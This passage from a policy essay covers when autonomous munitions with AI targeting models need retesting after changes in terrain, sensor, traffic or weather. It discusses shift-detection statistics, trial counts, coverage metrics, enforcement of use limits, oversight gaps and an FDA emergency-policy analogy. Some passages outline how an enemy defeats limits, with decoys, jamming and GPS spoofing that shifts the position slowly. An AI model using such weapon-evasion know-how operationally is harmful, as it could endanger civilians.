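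Engineers should write down how large a loss they expect in each combination before the results come out. This would test whether experts can judge the effect of a new environment without new flights, and nobody appears to have done it for Maven. The case for leaving retesting to officials' judgment would be much stronger if the forecasts were usually within a few points, while a compulsory test would be easier to defend if they were often wrong by 30.

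Such a trial would take a lot of work, since Liu and colleagues needed eight people for six months to collect their images and 14 people for about four months to label them. But the Pentagon could publish something useful sooner. It probably still has the Maven models from before the war in Ukraine and labelled images from Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. It could run the old models on all three sets of images and release the error rates for each set, without revealing where the sensors were or how the current software works.

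## How large a change should require new tests

A move from farmland to deep snow clearly calls for a new test, and a move to the next valley probably doesn't. Under Directive 3000.09, officials decide the cases in between by judging whether conditions differ "substantially". An army that wants a fixed rule instead has to choose a trigger, a change that automatically requires new testing or new approval. The trigger could be a change in a condition on a written list, a measurable difference in the camera's images, or a fall in the model's observed performance. An army probably needs all three, because each misses changes that another would detect.

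### When a listed condition changes

The simplest trigger for a new test is a list of the conditions already tested. The army records the terrain, seasons, cameras and traffic that testers covered, and any condition not on the list requires a new test. A commander can check the list before the first launch and doesn't need images from the new theatre to do so.

The main weakness of a list of changes that require new tests is that it includes only the changes people thought of. Few people would have listed tanks without turrets or farm trucks carrying rocket launchers. The wording also causes problems. If the list includes "snow", a light dusting on the roadside means the munition can't be used until it is tested again. If the entry is "more than 10 centimetres of snow", a tank under 8 centimetres requires no new test.

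Experiments can help show which conditions belong on the list. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes one method. Engineers build a test set that includes every combination of the conditions they care about. They then train the model from scratch several times, leaving out a different combination each time but keeping the amount of training data the same. If the model does worse on images with the missing combination, those conditions matter.

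On satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum tilt affected neither. The finding on season is weak. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report a p-value of 0.04 for it, which means that a difference this large would appear by chance 4 per cent of the time if season had no effect. Across five conditions and two measures, chance alone would produce at least one such value about a third of the time. The finding on tilt is more surprising, because changing the viewing angle greatly reduced performance in the radar experiments. An army therefore can't safely copy its list of conditions from work on a different sensor.

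### When the incoming images differ

A statistical trigger depends less on foresight. Engineers take a sample of images from the summer tests and another from the new theatre, then use a two-sample test to calculate whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares many versions of this test.

An image has too many pixels to compare directly, so the engineers first summarize it. The best summary in these experiments came from the trained model, which gives each image one score per class. For each class, the engineers run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in the two samples. Because they run one test per class, they require stronger evidence from each. With ten classes, a p-value has to fall below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 to signal a change.

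The table shows how often this method noticed artificial changes to small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large changes | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Small changes | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Changes to only one image in ten | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Removal of some images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Each figure averages a small number of runs, so the exact percentages are imprecise. The last row is still a concern for the munition, because extra lorries also change the mix of classes. Heavier traffic can make most of a model's alarms false, and it is among the hardest changes for this method to detect.

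An enemy can also defeat the test. The summary discards most of each image, so very different images can produce the same scores, and the test will miss a decoy that the model scores exactly like a tank. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not defend against worst-case attacks.

The test can also detect a change that is harmless. In one experiment, it detected a difference between pictures of objects turned between 0 and 175 degrees and pictures of the same objects turned between 180 and 355 degrees, but the classifier was no less accurate on the second set. It even detected a difference between the standard training and test images of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes lean slightly to the right in one of the two sets.

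In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) added three levels of fog to photographs and found that only the thickest consistently harmed a model's predictions. An army that grounded its munition after every statistical alarm would lose the use of it on many misty days when it still worked well.

### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal the error rate

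Estimating the model's accuracy in the new theatre directly would be better. Unarmed drones can collect thousands of images there in a day, but nobody knows what most of the vehicles in them are. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no single method can estimate accuracy from such images under every kind of shift, so any estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed.

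In an invented example, a crude model flags every vehicle with an angular outline as armoured. In a summer test of 500 armoured vehicles and 500 lorries, it flags 300 of the armoured vehicles and 100 of the lorries, so three-quarters of the vehicles it flags are armoured. In winter, a drone films 1,000 unidentified vehicles, and the model flags 240.

The same images fit two possible explanations, one in which three-quarters of the alarms are right and one in which only a quarter are. In the first, called covariate shift, an angular outline is as good a sign of armour as it was in summer, so 180 of the 240 flagged vehicles are armoured and 60 are lorries. In the second, called label shift, armoured vehicles and lorries each look just as they did in summer, and only the mix has changed. The drone then filmed 100 armoured vehicles and 900 lorries, and the model flagged 60 of the armoured vehicles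 and 180 of the lorries.

Estimates of this kind still have some use. Garg and colleagues propose a method based on the model's confidence in each prediction. If the model was 95 per cent accurate in summer, engineers find the confidence score that 95 per cent of the summer images exceeded. If only 80 per cent of the winter images exceed that score, they estimate that the model is 80 per cent accurate in winter. Across several collections of images and text, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

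The method works when a model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. A good decoy makes the model confident and wrong. An army could reasonably treat a low accuracy estimate as a reason to test, but it should not skip the test because the estimate is high.

### When performance falls

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should respond to harm, and ignore changes that do none. The user chooses a measure of error and a tolerance in advance, for example an increase of 5 percentage points. Let R_S be the error rate in the original conditions, R_T the rate in the new ones and ε the tolerance. The alarm should sound only when

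R_T > R_S + ε

Neither rate is known exactly, so the method uses cautious estimates of both. It calculates the highest plausible value of R_S from the original test and updates the lowest plausible value of R_T as checked results arrive from the new theatre. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible R_T exceeds the highest plausible R_S by more than the tolerance. In one simulation, uncertainty about the original rate added about 2.5 points to the highest plausible R_S even with 1,000 test images, so an army with few summer images would get a slower alarm.

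The calculation accounts for repeated checking, which an ordinary test does not. Suppose an army runs an ordinary test every week on fresh images, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93 per cent, and crews would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level fixed beforehand.

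The choice of error measure matters as much as the statistics. Overall accuracy can rise while the munition attacks more lorries, so the army should monitor the share of lorries that the model flags. It also has to decide when to start counting, because an average over a long period can hide a sudden change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average error over the whole period since monitoring began. If the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of 900 lorries in autumn and 40 per cent of the next 100 in snow, that average is still only 8.5 per cent. An alarm set at 10 per cent, 5 points above the autumn rate, would not go off until the model had examined more than 150 lorries in snow.

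Restarting the count whenever a listed condition changes would solve this for snow, but not for a change that nobody has noticed. Other methods try to detect when a change occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of one such method grows as the harm gets smaller. The worst failures would therefore be detected soonest, but a moderate rise in wrongful attacks could continue for a long time.

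Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also needs true answers for some of the images, although they may arrive late. If those answers come from the munition's own attacks, the method may not raise an alarm until people have died. Suppose the army accepts hitting the wrong vehicle in 15 per cent of attacks, but in snow the true rate is 50 per cent. If investigators check six attacks and find that three hit lorries by mistake, they have just enough evidence, at the usual 5 per cent level, that the rate is above 15 per cent. This assumes that they check only once and can inspect every wreck. An army should therefore get most of its answers by running the model on video of roads where it already knows the vehicles, and rely on errors in combat only as a last warning.

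### How many errors the traffic allows

A change in traffic is the easiest to turn into a numerical rule, because arithmetic can replace much of the testing. The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects a model examines. If r is the share of targets the model detects, f the share of other objects it wrongly flags and b the base rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose the munition's model detects 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. If half of all objects are targets, 97.8 per cent of its alarms are correct, but this falls to 47.9 per cent if only one object in fifty is a target.

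Officials can also use the same formula to calculate the highest error rate they can accept, given the traffic and the share of alarms that must be correct, say 90 per cent. The last column of the table gives the number of other vehicles that testers would have to show the model, with no false alarms, to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below that limit.

| Share of objects that are targets | Correct alarms at a 2% error rate | Highest error rate for 90% correct alarms | Trials without an error |
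|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 97.8% | 10% | 29 |
| One in six | 90% | 2% | 149 |
| One in fifty | 47.9% | 0.2% | 1,467 |

If this munition moves from a front where half the vehicles are armoured to one where a sixth are, it needs no new test of its error rate on lorries, as long as the lorries look the same. On a road where only one vehicle in fifty is a target, it needs a better model or some restriction on its use. A test of 29 lorries would have been enough evidence for the first front but far too little for the road.

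The rule depends on a decent estimate of traffic in enemy territory. Officials who are unsure should assume the lowest plausible share of targets in that traffic. They must also choose the 90 per cent figure themselves, because the formula does not determine how many wrong alarms are acceptable.

### How many trials are enough

If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers increase n until that chance falls below 5 per cent. They need 299 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

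Even a good model will probably fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, would complete 299 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. Allowing one error in 473 trials is fairer and gives the same confidence. In either case, the trials have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one lorry are closer to a single trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The testers need many lorries, in different places and on different flights.

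The number of trials grows quickly when a weapon has to work in many conditions. Five terrains, four seasons, four light conditions, three sensors and five enemy countermeasures make 1,200 combinations. At 299 trials each, testing every combination would take 358,800 trials, more than anyone will fly.

Spreading 299 trials over all the combinations would take less testing, but a failure in one of them could be missed in the average. A model that wrongly flags 20 per cent of lorries in one of 25 equally common combinations, and none in the others, wrongly flags only 0.8 per cent overall, which meets a 1 per cent limit.

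Pairwise testing is a common compromise in software engineering. Testers choose a small set of combinations in which every pair of values, such as snow and the new camera, appears together at least once. For the five factors above, 25 combinations are enough, which require 7,475 trials.

Testing only 25 combinations saves trials because it does not aim to catch faults that need three or more conditions at once. The five factors can form 723 triples of conditions, such as snow, low sun and the new camera. Each combination contains 10 triples, so 25 combinations cover at most 250, leaving about two-thirds or more untested. Covering every triple would take at least 100 combinations, or 29,900 trials.

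A pairwise test can miss failures that need three or more conditions, and whether this matters depends on how common those failures are. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that roughly 40 per cent of failures in a web server were each caused by a single value and about another 30 per cent by a pair, which leaves about 30 per cent that a pairwise test could miss. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, reports that almost all software failures involve between one and six factors. These studies concern ordinary software, in which a bug usually appears whenever its conditions are met. A targeting model may fail on some snowy lorries and not others, and there is no equivalent count for such models.

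In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Tate and Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, doubt that a small set of tests can show how an autonomous system will perform in untested conditions. Testers can try a car tyre on a few well-chosen combinations of road, water and temperature because they can use physics to predict how it will perform in between. This works only if testers know which factors matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it might change suddenly. Tate and Sparrow expect autonomous systems to violate at least one of these conditions. They thought nobody yet knew how to determine how much testing would be enough.

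They recommend searching hard for failures rather than doing the minimum testing needed to support a pass. A separate team would look for the combinations of snow, light and camera angle that make the munition mistake a lorry for a tank. This is a good way to find faults, but an official would still need a way to decide when the team may stop.

### Which combinations nobody has tested

An army rarely needs a weapon to work in all 1,200 combinations at once. It needs to know which ones occur in the new theatre and which of those its testers have already covered. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for this kind of comparison, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the formula. For pairs of conditions, it is

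share of new pairs = (pairs in the theatre that no test included) / (all pairs in the theatre)

The result is 0 if testers have covered every pair and 1 if they have covered none. The army can calculate it from records such as dates, places and camera types, before deployment and without labelling any images.

In Lanus and Freeman's example, models recognise aircraft in overhead images of California. A model trained on Southern California did worse in the north, while one trained on the north did just as well in the south. The coverage figures in the 2024 slides by Lanus and colleagues fit this pattern, with 12 per cent of the northern pairs missing from the southern images but only 2 per cent of the southern pairs missing from the northern ones. The measure depends on the direction of the move, as a trigger for new tests should, because a munition tested in both snow and sun can move to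 a sunny theatre more safely than one tested only in sun can move to a snowy one.

In the invented case, every vehicle in the new theatre appears over snow, through the new camera and in heavy traffic, and some are decoys. Suppose the army tests each of these changes separately, flying the old camera over snow, the new camera over green fields, and so on. Each new condition then appears in some test, so a simple checklist would be complete. But six of the theatre's nine pairs of conditions are still untested, including snow with the new camera, so the share of new pairs is 67 per cent.

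Testing the conditions together is safer and takes fewer trials. Two combinations (snow, new camera and heavy traffic, with decoys and without) cover every condition on the list that occurs in the theatre. At 299 trials each, they require 598 trials on lorries, compared with 7,475 for a weapon that might be used anywhere. The difference is a strong argument for testing for a specific theatre, but an approval based on those tests should cover only that theatre.

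The measure records only whether a combination appeared in the tests, not whether the model passed. As Lanus and Freeman acknowledge, it also does not count how often each combination appeared. A single photograph of a lorry in snow would therefore count as coverage. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness (having data on every combination) from representativeness (having the combinations in the right proportions). European aviation guidance requires both, but most research has dealt only with completeness. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage measures varies greatly between datasets.

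*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lists the untested regions of an operating domain. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method reduced the space to be tested by roughly 60 per cent without losing any combination relevant to safety. The same reduction in the munition's 1,200 combinations would leave 480, or 143,520 trials. That is still too many, so a list of untested regions is more useful for deciding where to prohibit a weapon than for testing it everywhere.

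Lanus and colleagues describe a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. The sponsor uses the model if its coverage is good enough, or another model if that one has better coverage. Where specific gaps remain, the system alerts people to supervise it, or developers collect images from the gaps and retrain it. In a separate experiment, adding a few images chosen to fill the gaps improved accuracy more than adding the same number at random.

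### A table of triggers

The table below is an original proposal that combines the three kinds of trigger. No government or regulator has adopted it. A short local test checks the existing model under one new condition. Full revalidation, done after any retraining, tests the model under the combinations of conditions that the army expects in the theatre, using images that only independent testers hold.

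| Change | No new test | Short local test | Full revalidation | Evidence required | Restriction until the weapon passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Ground of a type already tested with this camera | One new type of ground | The short test fails, or most pairs of conditions are new | 299 civilian vehicles without a false alarm (more in heavy traffic), and the detection rate for known tanks | An operator confirms every target |
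| Sensor and angle | Identical part, within the tested angles | New camera of the same type, or a view outside the tested angles | Different kind of sensor, such as heat instead of light | The same vehicles filmed with both sensors or from both angles | Keep the old camera, or have an operator confirm every target |
| Population | Recalculated precision still meets the limit | New types of civilian vehicle | Precision falls below the limit, so developers must change the model or threshold | A traffic estimate and a measured error rate | Attack only where reconnaissance finds no civilian traffic |
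| Season and weather | Conditions already tested on this terrain | First snow, or a new time of day | The short test fails, or snow comes with new terrain or a new camera | As for terrain, with separate results for snow | No autonomous attacks over snow |
| Adversary | Decoys and disguises already tested | A new decoy or disguise | The enemy puts civilian vehicles to military use | Trials against copies built by a separate team | No autonomous attacks where the new decoy or vehicle has appeared |

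The table has no row for statistical alarms because they do not identify the cause. When the incoming images set off an alarm, someone should identify a sample of the vehicles within days. If the model is wrong about too many of them, the army applies the restriction for the most likely cause and starts the test for that cause.

The hypothetical munition needs full revalidation because it will have a new camera as well as snow to deal with. An army in a hurry could fit the old cameras instead and run short, separate tests for snow and for decoys. It would also have to check the munition's precision in the heavier traffic, and it would still not have tested snow and decoys together.

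Supporters of all five views would reject something here. Advocates of legal limits would reject the population row outright, because it lets the munition attack vehicles among civilian traffic as long as enough of its alarms are correct. Supporters of the United States directive would dislike the same row because it replaces an official's judgment of acceptable risk with a fixed number. Aviation engineers could also object to it, because if officials approved the weapon on the assumption of light traffic, a new calculation would not be enough under the FAA's current definition of a significant change.

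If the original approval covered only summer, a regulator who followed medical-device practice would reject the short test for snow, because winter would be a new use that needs a new application. Advocates of speed would accept most of the short tests but reject the restrictions in the terrain and season rows when the chance of a fault looks small and soldiers have no other weapon. They would also have a fair complaint about the adversary row, because the enemy may abandon a decoy before testers finish copying it.

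Experiments could help set some of the thresholds. Lanus and colleagues have built a tool that plots changes in a model's performance against changes in coverage. The Pentagon could make such a plot from Maven's past deployments, with one point for each move to a new theatre. If performance losses were always small when fewer than, say, 5 per cent of the pairs were new, that figure would make a sensible trigger. If the points were scattered, officials would have reason to distrust any single cut-off. The two Californian results suggest a pattern, but they are far too few to set a threshold.

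Investigators could also go through known failures of targeting models and count how many conditions had to combine to cause each one, as NIST did for software. If most failures took only one or two, pairwise testing would be a reasonable standard for weapons approved for use anywhere. If many took three, armies would have to run the larger test that covers three-way combinations or approve their weapons for fewer places.

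Neither study could determine what share of alarms must be correct. Officials already accept some level of error whenever they approve a weapon, and the population row would require them to record that level.

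## Whether limits on use can be enforced in war

A restriction such as "no autonomous attacks over snow" protects people only if the army follows it until testing is finished, and the army may need the weapon most during those weeks. Software inside the munition can enforce some limits and the people who launch it can enforce others, but somebody further from the front has to notice when both fail.

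### What the munition can check for itself

Before each attack, software can compare a reading from the munition's instruments with a stored limit, and cancel the attack if the reading falls outside it. This works well for limits on things the instruments measure directly, but badly for limits that depend on recognising what is on the ground.

| Limit | How the munition could check it | How the check can fail |
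|---|---|---|
| Area | Satellite navigation and motion sensors | The enemy jams or imitates the satellite signals |
| Time | Internal clock | Someone enters the wrong end time |
| Altitude | Air pressure, with a map of ground heights | The map is wrong or the munition has lost its position |
| Camera and mode | Part number and settings | A repaired camera keeps its old number but has a different lens |
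| Share of civilian vehicles | Only by using the targeting model | The model miscounts the lorries it misidentifies |
| New enemy tactics | No reliable check | Nobody has described the tactic to the software |

The check on civilian traffic is circular because it relies on the targeting model's own classifications. Suppose an army allows attacks only where at least a third of the vehicles are armoured. On a snowy road with 2 tanks and 48 lorries, the model detects both tanks but misclassifies 40 per cent of the lorries as armour. It counts about 21 armoured vehicles and 29 lorries, so the munition calculates that 42 per cent of the vehicles are armoured, when the true figure is 4 per cent, and the limit fails to prevent the attack.

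Developers can also add a check that blocks an attack when an image looks too unlike the training images. It usually compares the model's internal summary of the new image with summaries of the old ones, and developers choose how large a difference to allow. A stricter cut-off lets fewer snow images through but also stops more harmless flights. Suppose the check blocks 95 per cent of lorries in snow, and the model mistakes 40 per cent of the rest for armour. A munition that passes 24 lorries still has a 38 per cent chance of attacking one, assuming the errors are independent. That is much lower than the near certainty without the check, but still too high for the check to replace a test in snow. The check also won't block an attack on a convincing decoy, because the decoy looks like the targets in the training images, and it needs its own tests in each new environment.

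### When the enemy jams navigation

A geographic limit works only if the munition can determine its position. Satellite navigation signals are very weak at the ground, so a transmitter near the front can jam them. The munition then has to estimate its position from sensors that measure its acceleration and rotation. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is roughly ½bt².

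In this invented example, b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. The army has limited attacks to a square 5 kilometres on each side. To guarantee that the munition stays inside the square, its distance from each edge must be at least its largest possible position error.

| Time without a signal | Possible error | Share of the area still usable |
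|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 72 m | 94% |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 8% |
| 12 minutes | 2,592 m | None |

Better sensors slow the growth of error in a munition's estimated position. A camera can also correct the estimate by matching the ground to a stored map, although snow may hide the landmarks. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because the munition may calculate that it is still inside the permitted area after it has left. Comparing the satellite position with the motion sensors exposes a sudden jump, but an enemy can avoid detection by shifting the false position slowly.

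When a munition can't reliably determine its position, it can continue or abort, for example by disarming its warhead and flying towards an empty field. Some munitions will attack outside the permitted area if they all continue. But if they all abort as soon as they lose their navigation signal, the enemy can protect a whole column with a jammer, and the army will be tempted to switch off the abort rule.

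A sensible compromise is to let the munition continue while its margin of error still fits inside the area, and to make it abort after that. In the example, five minutes of jamming would close off a third of the square. The army could allow less time near a town and more over empty sea. It could also let a munition finish an attack if an operator had confirmed the target before the signal disappeared.

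All these checks are software that the army controls. The army can lock them so that crews need a code from the test authority to change them. This would prevent a tired crew from removing a limit on its own, but a general who can give orders to the test authority can get the code.

### Who knows the limits, and who may refuse

Commanders decide who can approve a launch, a power called release authority, and issue rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. US Defense Department strategy documents keep responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. These people can enforce a limit on a weapon's use only if they know what the limit is.

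In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects troops to be responsible for deciding when to deploy AI systems, and argues that human control requires a robust understanding of a system's "operating boundaries". Testers know the munition was flown only in summer. The crew learns this if the testers record it and it is included in the approval, the manual and the training. The information can be lost at any step, as it was when the description of MCAS was cut from the 737 MAX's draft crew manual.

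Sometimes the army may not have the information to pass on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten Pentagon components, including all the military services, in the summer of 2025 and published the results in October 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the report on the blog Bot Mutiny, says the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If a supplier won't reveal that all its training images show summer, the army can't know to warn soldiers about using the model in snow. The Marine Corps reported that the department's tools for responsible AI were unavailable in its classified environment, where much of the work on targeting takes place.

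Soldiers may learn more by helping to develop a model. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes how an Army research centre adapted target-recognition software for drone missions with feedback from an operational unit. Those soldiers have probably seen some of the software's mistakes. But adapting a model can also make its written test records out of date, and a unit that receives the software later won't have the same experience. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, but results from the desert there are a poor guide to how the software would perform in a snowy forest.

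A crew that knows the limits may still find it hard to refuse an order to launch outside them. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and an order to use an approved weapon in untested conditions is not usually unlawful on its face. A lieutenant who refuses while another unit is under fire risks a court martial and the contempt of his colleagues.

A rule would be easier to enforce if it gave crews no authority to launch outside the listed conditions unless a named senior commander signed an exception. A lieutenant who wanted to launch outside those conditions would then ask for a signature instead of disobeying an order. The US Navy similarly requires separate clearances for flights outside the manual's limits. Exceptions would have to be quick to request, or crews would stop asking for them.

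A limit can also fail when an exception to it depends on the system's own classification of targets. The Patriot units that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could engage missiles. The system classified both aircraft as missiles, which put the shootdowns within the units' role. An order to "attack only armoured vehicles" has the same defect if it relies on the targeting model to identify them.

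Human review seems to have stayed in place when Maven's models failed in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. The reviewers had some time to check the models' output, which the crew of an air-defence battery may not have.

Logs make it possible to tell afterwards whether anyone broke a limit. For each launch, a useful log would record the place, time, weather, camera and software version, the limits in force, and the name of anyone who overrode them. The launcher should keep this record, because the munition will be destroyed and jamming may block any pictures it sends before impact.

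### Who watches after deployment

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) issues guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department made the CDAO subordinate to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also approves autonomous weapons for development and sets up the board that removes barriers to fielding, so one office is now responsible for both oversight and faster fielding.

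The CDAO's Responsible AI Division also both promotes AI and checks it. Officials told GAO that the division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also easing policy barriers. KJZZ reported that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they thought the true number was probably higher. Even a full staff of ten was not meant to monitor all of these uses itself, but three people can hardly check whether the services are monitoring them.

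GAO asked each of the ten components about one project. Seven respondents expected monitoring to continue after deployment and three did not know whether it would, according to EconoTimes. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, so an organisation can evidently have an oversight body while the people building a system don't know whether it will be monitored.

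These answers are limited evidence either way. GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, and not all of them were weapons. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed. It also asked about plans, so the seven positive answers do not show that monitoring takes place.

The principles come from a 2021 memo, which GAO's Alissa Czyz described as "not a department instruction" in the NPR story that KJZZ carried. Directive 3000.09 is stronger, because it requires a service to provide for monitoring of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The published accounts do not link officials' answers to particular projects, so they do not show whether officials on those weapons programmes gave firmer answers than the rest.

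The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they faced during the gap. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete as of April 2026. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

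Both steps would help, but neither would determine who can withdraw a weapon. The service that owns the munition can stop using it, but that service also paid for the munition and may have no other weapon to send. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX over the objections of airlines because it did not depend on the aircraft to carry passengers. An army could copy part of this arrangement by letting its independent testers suspend one weapon's autonomous mode in one theatre. Only the defence minister could reverse the suspension, and only in writing. The minister might reverse it every time, but there would be a record of who had accepted the risk.

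Getting errors reported is also difficult because the unit that attacked a lorry by mistake is often the only one that knows, and it has little reason to report the mistake if doing so leads straight to an investigation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from the AI they buy and apply them to later purchases. For a targeting model, those lessons would have to include errors at the front. Crews would report more of these errors if an honest mistake inside the approved limits did not end a career.

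Outsiders also need to know whom to ask. The UK Ministry of Defence has senior officers for responsible AI and published their report, *Laying the Groundwork*, in 2025. A public report gives a parliament something specific to question, though it doesn't prove that monitoring is good.

### An enemy who learns the limits

An enemy can discover just by observing attacks that a munition attacks on its own only in daylight. If half of all attacks would otherwise come at night, ten daytime attacks in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. An observant enemy will therefore start moving its tanks after dark once it has seen ten attacks.

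Some limits are harder for an enemy to exploit without putting itself at a disadvantage. An enemy that stays outside a permitted area gives up the use of that area, which may be what the army wanted. Moving only at night slows a convoy down. But driving tanks among civilian lorries may hinder the enemy very little, and it puts the lorry drivers in greater danger from every weapon, not only this one. The laws of war prohibit using civilians as shields, but an enemy willing to do so still benefits from the limit.

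The enemy can also trigger the munition's safety checks. It might jam navigation to force an abort, or paint strange patterns on its vehicles so that the software rejects them as unfamiliar. These tricks are more useful against a munition with a safer default.

The objection that an enemy can exploit limits on a weapon's use is serious when the weapon is banned outright in certain conditions, but weaker when only autonomous attacks are limited. If the munition can still attack at night when an operator confirms the target, the enemy benefits only from whatever effectiveness the munition loses by needing confirmation. That loss may be large where jamming cuts the operator's radio link, and small elsewhere. The army can also keep detailed limits secret and publish only broad ones, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that it obeys them.

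### How an emergency loosened a medical rule

The FDA's handling of COVID-19 antibody tests shows how quickly limits on use can fail when the public badly wants a product. On 16 March 2020, the agency announced that it would not object if manufacturers sold the tests, which look for signs of past infection, before it had reviewed them. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by agency officials Shah and Shuren, describes the policy's limits. Manufacturers had to validate their tests, notify the agency and label the tests properly. Only certified laboratories were supposed to use them, and nobody was to diagnose an infection based on an antibody test alone.

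This resembles an interim approval for a weapon. The agency accepted more uncertainty about the product and relied on restrictions to contain the risk.

The number of COVID-19 antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, according to MD+DI, a trade publication. Some companies falsely claimed FDA approval, and others promoted their tests for diagnosis or use at home. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests in the mistaken belief that they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97 per cent, meaning that 97 of every 100 people without antibodies would test negative. The real figure was close to 20 per cent, so about 80 of every 100 would have tested positive.

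On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged officials to deploy antibody tests rapidly. By 9 April, a House subcommittee was asking the FDA about consumer fraud.

On 4 May the FDA changed the policy to require commercial manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data within 10 business days of notifying the agency. Tests had to detect at least 90 per cent of positive samples and correctly identify at least 95 per cent of negative ones. Manufacturers could apparently still begin selling before the FDA had decided, but it would soon see their evidence.

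Tightening the rule did not undo its earlier effects. West and colleagues found that the FDA issued no recalls of tests already sold, although by spring 2021 it had banned distribution of 240 tests from its list. According to Quartz, it also sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on an import inspection list. In August 2020, the health department loosened a related rule by removing advance review of tests that laboratories develop themselves. It called such review "duplicative", and the Pentagon's counter-drone memo treats repeated safety reviews similarly.

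Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the March policy "flawed". MD+DI quotes them as writing that they would not again allow such tests on the market without review, "even within the limits we initially imposed". MedTech Dive reports that they also blamed government officials who promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reports that they recommended preparing before the next emergency so that tests could be developed quickly. The equivalent for an army would be to film lorries in snow before the war.

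The comparison has limits. Many of the worst tests came from dishonest sellers, and an army has little reason to defraud itself. The FDA also maintained that early tests had produced useful information about the spread of the disease. An army owns its munitions, so it can recall them or disable a mode more easily than a regulator can retrieve test kits from thousands of buyers.

The army is worse placed than the FDA to learn of faults from outsiders. The FDA reversed its policy on antibody tests after seven weeks partly because the National Cancer Institute was testing them independently, and hospitals could also compare results. Nobody outside the army can buy a munition and test it on a snowy road. There may be no public failure to force a review, so an expiry date matters more for an interim army approval than it did for the antibody tests.

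### Could an army keep to coarse limits?

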